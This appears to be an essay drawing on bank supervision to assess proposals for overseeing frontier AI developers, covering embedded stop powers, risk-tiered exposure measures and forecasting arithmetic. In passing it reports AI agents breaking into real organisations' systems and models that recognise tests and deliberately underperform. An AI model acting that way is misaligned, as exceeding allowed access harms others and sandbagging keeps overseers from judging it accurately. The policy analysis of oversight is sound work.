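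It is less clear how much the team would achieve once it was inside. The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the same logs might have questioned the traffic in May, or might have accepted the engineers' view that it was minor, just as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners seem to have shared its managers' belief that depositors would stay loyal.

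### A supervisor who can stop a training run

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that this plan copies bank supervisors' access but not their authority. A bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can also take a series of increasingly severe steps, which everyone knows in advance, and can eventually order the bank to stop an activity.

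Their own design puts an independent team inside each developer. All the participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would use it to pay the teams. A team with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to the outside body, with a time limit at each stage. One person, who would not report to the chief executive, could stop any of three things:

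- the start of a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment

The developers would set this up by contract because a law would take longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite New York's banks as a precedent. Before the Federal Reserve existed, the banks' shared clearing house inspected any member whose financial health was in doubt and could suspend or expel weak ones. But those banks had a strong reason to police one another, since a run on one could spread to the rest, whereas an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has to stop.

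A developer could also withdraw from the contract to avoid a costly stop, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the contract would be weakest when it was most needed. They suggest that the power to stop should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, and that legislation should eventually replace the contract.

Their other proposal is easier to try. Each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope set in advance. It would also say beforehand what the reviewers must finish before the next big step. Suppose a developer completes a new model every four months and a review takes six. After two years it will have built six models, and one team will have reviewed three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model was finished.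 The developer would have to wait, or the reviewers would have to work faster, and adding staff might not speed up a review.

Nobody has tested any of this on an AI developer, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They also recognise the problem seen at Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had strong powers but did not fully use them. A person inside an AI developer with the right to stop a training run might hesitate in the same way.

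### Buffers and early warnings

Examiners who study one firm at a time can miss a danger building up at several. After 2008, bank regulators added "macro-prudential" rules, which are meant to protect the whole financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts them to the models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable.

The first part of the design is an early warning system. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. A government coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. The groups would have agreed in advance how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator could notice when the same trick defeated two developers'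 safeguards within a few weeks, which neither developer could see alone. No American agency can compel such reports, so Mehta proposes a voluntary trial.

The second part imitates capital requirements. A bank with riskier assets needs more capital, and a developer with a riskier model would need more testing and tighter controls. The main measure estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

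exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. In Mehta's invented example, a company uses a model as an internal research agent. It took 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train, and it scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The company has disclosed only some of what the agent can do, so the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The rules would use those higher figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25 and put the model in the strictest tier. This clever design puts the company at a disadvantage for withholding information. The example also includes two other measures.

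| Measure | Model's score | Strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 6.4 × 10^25 | Starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Hours of safety testing, adjusted for the testers' independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 required |
| How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 required |

The company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to shared code until an audit, and let in outside evaluators. It could not give the agent more users or tools in the meantime.

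The adjustment for testing hours works in a sensible direction. The company's own staff tested for 1,200 hours, which count at only 30 percent because the staff are not independent. A government institute tested for 80 hours, which count at 40 percent because the company limited its access. All 80 would count if the institute had full access, so the company has a reason to grant it.

The measure would still be easy to game. A company could reach the required 1,000 hours without any outsiders by having its own staff do 3,333 hours, which is less than two people's work for a year. Mehta expects gaming and suggests discounting repetitive tests. Mehta also suggests requiring developers to publish a standard score beside their own, an idea borrowed from banking. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank can't use its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard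 method gives.

A deeper flaw is that the autonomy scale is relative, with 1 meaning the most autonomous system anyone has built so far. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous at once, their scores would stay the same. The reach score has the same problem. David Beim criticised New York Fed examiners for a similar practice, judging banks against one another. A system meant to detect danger across a whole industry needs at least some fixed points on its scale.

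Mehta would also tighten the requirements when AI capabilities were rising quickly and relax them in calmer periods. Officials would make the final decision, but they would have to justify it by reference to a published indicator. This might reduce the leniency Tarullo expects in a boom, because anyone could see when officials had ignored the indicator.

### Comparing AI and banks feature by feature

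These proposals depend on AI resembling banking in the ways that matter. The table compares the two on nine features that could affect how well officials oversee them.

| Feature | Banks | Frontier AI developers | Is AI easier or harder to oversee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Examiners can read a loan file, though complex trading is harder to judge | Developers can't fully explain why a model acts as it does, but testers can run it thousands of times | Harder |
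| Speed | Bad loans usually build up over years, though a run takes days | New models arrive every few months, and agents can do harm in minutes | Harder |
| Number of firms | Thousands | Perhaps three to six in the United States | Easier |
| Cost of failure | Severe, but deposit insurance and emergency loans limit it | Possibly much worse, and some harm would be permanent | Harder |
| Agreed measure of risk | Capital ratios, with known flaws | None | Harder |
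| Feedback from small failures | Small banks fail fairly often, mostly because of bad loans | Minor incidents are common and leave logs, but the developers hold the logs | Mixed |
| Public demand for strictness | Very little in good times | Some developers and their staff openly ask for restraint | Easier, for now |
| Legal powers | Officials can inspect, order repairs and close a bank | The EU can demand access, but most governments rely on reports or consent | Harder, until laws change |
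| Rivalry between states | Countries compete for business but share basic standards | Governments fear falling behind a military rival | Harder |

Six of the nine features make AI harder to oversee, but the count is a poor guide because the features differ in importance and some could change quickly. For example, a single law could give American officials a bank examiner's powers over AI developers. The small number of developers is an advantage only while building a leading model stays expensive.

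AI regulators could gain an advantage over bank examiners in finding small failures. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found four cases, or about one in 35,000, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A bank examiner has no comparable way to search for every time a manager ignored a risk. But Anthropic did the search itself and chose to publish the result, so officials would need the right to search the logs themselves. Small failures can also mislead regulators, as the bad loans of 2008 misled the Federal Reserve when it planned its examiners' hours at Silicon Valley Bank.

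AI companies may stop supporting strict regulation if a regulator orders them to stop. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported slowing AI progress, whereas it is hard to imagine the largest banks asking for less lending in a boom. But Anthropic alone had made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A delay would be very expensive for a company with commitments of that size and for its investors.

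Banking is probably least useful as a guide to rivalry between states. Britain could accept losing some lending to foreign banks as a result of its stricter capital requirements. A government will be much less willing to be strict if it thinks it could lose a military lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Arms control may be a better comparison. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. But checking what a rival is training in a data centre is much harder than counting missiles.

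### Supervision without a capital ratio

The most technical objection to copying bank supervision is that an AI developer has nothing like a capital ratio and its models can't be read like a loan file. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, Juneja and Sane (2026) compare banks' traditional credit scorecards with the AI models banks use. A scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, so an examiner could trace each factor to a document and ask why the bank used it. An AI model may change continually and give different answers to the same question, and often the bank only rents it. If regulators respond by demanding more documents, Juneja and Sane expect banks to choose the models that are easiest to document, which may not be the best ones.

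A developer at least owns its model and can keep a copy of each version. But officials would lack the checks that make bank figures hard to fake. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' equity, so an auditor can look for numbers that don't add up. Investors also reprice a listed bank's shares every day. Mehta points out that AI capability has no equivalent accounting rule and that no market continuously prices a developer's risk. Ratios and tiers for AI could look rigorous and give people false confidence.

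This objection slightly overstates how reliable capital ratios are, since Silicon Valley Bank's looked healthy until it failed. Examiners can also put a model through the same crisis repeatedly, which they can't do with a bank. But these tests can also mislead, because researchers have shown that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

Supporters of supervision reply that the lack of a good measure is a reason to choose it. If nobody knows the right number, any numerical rule will probably be wrong, and officials who can inspect a company and use their judgement should do better. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe, while regulators watch closely how developers meet them. The principles would turn into more specific rules as knowledge improved. They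 list several assumptions behind this recommendation, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. They accept that anyone who rejects the assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

The banking evidence supports part of this reply. Rules alone did not restrain the Dallas thrifts after their supervisors left. Examiners also usually find at least some of a failing bank's problems, including ones that no rule covers.

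But the evidence suggests that officials are much worse at judging when to act. State and federal examiners disagreed about the same banks, and in both the Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse cases, officials hesitated even after identifying a serious risk. A system that relies more on discretion will require more of these judgements. They may also be harder to make without an agreed measure, because an examiner who wants to delay a release can't point to a limit that the developer has broken. The developer's experts can always argue, sometimes correctly, that the tests are ambiguous.

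The lack of a measure of AI risk is therefore a good reason to let officials decide what to examine, but a poor reason to let them decide freely whether to act on what they find, because a rule requiring action doesn't need such a measure. For example, the law could bar a developer with a serious finding still open after 60 days from releasing its next model unless the head of the agency signs a public explanation. Prompt corrective action often came too late for banks because it relied on reported capital, which banks could manipulate. Developers couldn't manipulate a date in the same way. An official who wants to avoid a dispute could still classify the finding as minor, but that would leave a record, and a second team could review a sample of the classifications.

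What happens when officials do nothing also matters. A bank keeps operating while its examiner hesitates, and in Wills's design a developer that had accepted supervision apparently would too. A drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Requiring advance approval for AI would make hesitation safer, but it would also repeat the delays in drug review that seem to have caused many deaths. Advance approval makes most sense for the few steps that nobody could undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

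Regulators can supervise a system that nobody can read when the potential harms are milder. Juneja and Sane suggest requiring banks to build AI systems whose results officials can observe, trace to a cause and reverse. In their example, a bank uses AI to decide which late borrowers get a phone call and which get a text message. The bank records every decision along with the version of the model that made it, and keeps a small share of accounts on the old method. If one group of borrowers starts to do worse, the bank can detect this by comparing the two methods and switch back the same day.

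That would suit many everyday uses of AI, but it works only when harm is frequent enough to measure and mild enough to undo. Juneja and Sane want limits set in advance, such as automatic cut-offs, for catastrophic or irreversible harms. The worst risks from frontier models are of this kind, and a developer can't keep a small share of the world on the old method.

### Weighing the old record against the new

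A forecaster who thinks banking is partly relevant can combine its record with the direct evidence on AI. The simplest way is a weighted average:

forecast = *w* × banking record + (1 − *w*) × AI record.

The weight *w* should depend on how similar the forecaster thinks the two are and on how much AI evidence there is. One way to set it is to ask how many AI cases the whole banking record is worth. If the answer is *k*, and there have been *n* AI cases, then

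*w* = *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*).

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose bank supervisors stop 63 percent of serious problems in time, and AI officials have so far stopped 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. The table shows the forecast share of serious AI problems that officials will stop. The last column assumes that AI officials have still stopped 40 percent after 50 cases.

| What the banking record is worth | Forecast after 5 AI cases | Forecast after 50 AI cases |
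|---|---|---|
| 1 AI case (hardly similar) | 44% | 40% |
| 10 AI cases (fairly similar) | 55% | 44% |
| 100 AI cases (very similar) | 62% | 55% |

With only five cases, the forecast depends mostly on how similar the forecaster assumes banking and AI to be. By 50 cases, the gap between the first two forecasters has shrunk by about two-thirds. Someone who treats banking as nearly the same as AI will take much longer to change his mind, which is a reason to be careful about claiming a close resemblance.

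A single average can also mislead, because AI may resemble banking in one respect and not in another. Officials have to see a problem and act on it in time to stop it. Suppose bank supervisors see 90 percent of serious problems and act in time on 70 percent of those, which gives the same 63 percent. In the five AI cases, officials saw only 40 percent of the problems (two of five) but got 100 percent of those fixed.

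Access to AI developers is very different from access to banks, so a forecaster might give the banking record a weight of only 0.2 for seeing problems. Officials' reluctance to impose costly fixes is probably much the same everywhere, and the two easy fixes say little about it, so she might give banking a weight of 0.8 for acting:

share seen = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

share acted on = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

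share stopped = 50% × 76% = 38%.

This forecast is lower than either record because it combines the poor access of the new AI bodies with the slowness of the old bank supervisors. A weighted average of the two records would fall between them. By the same method, if a new law let officials see 90 percent of serious problems and they acted no faster than before, the share they stopped would rise from 38 to 68 percent.
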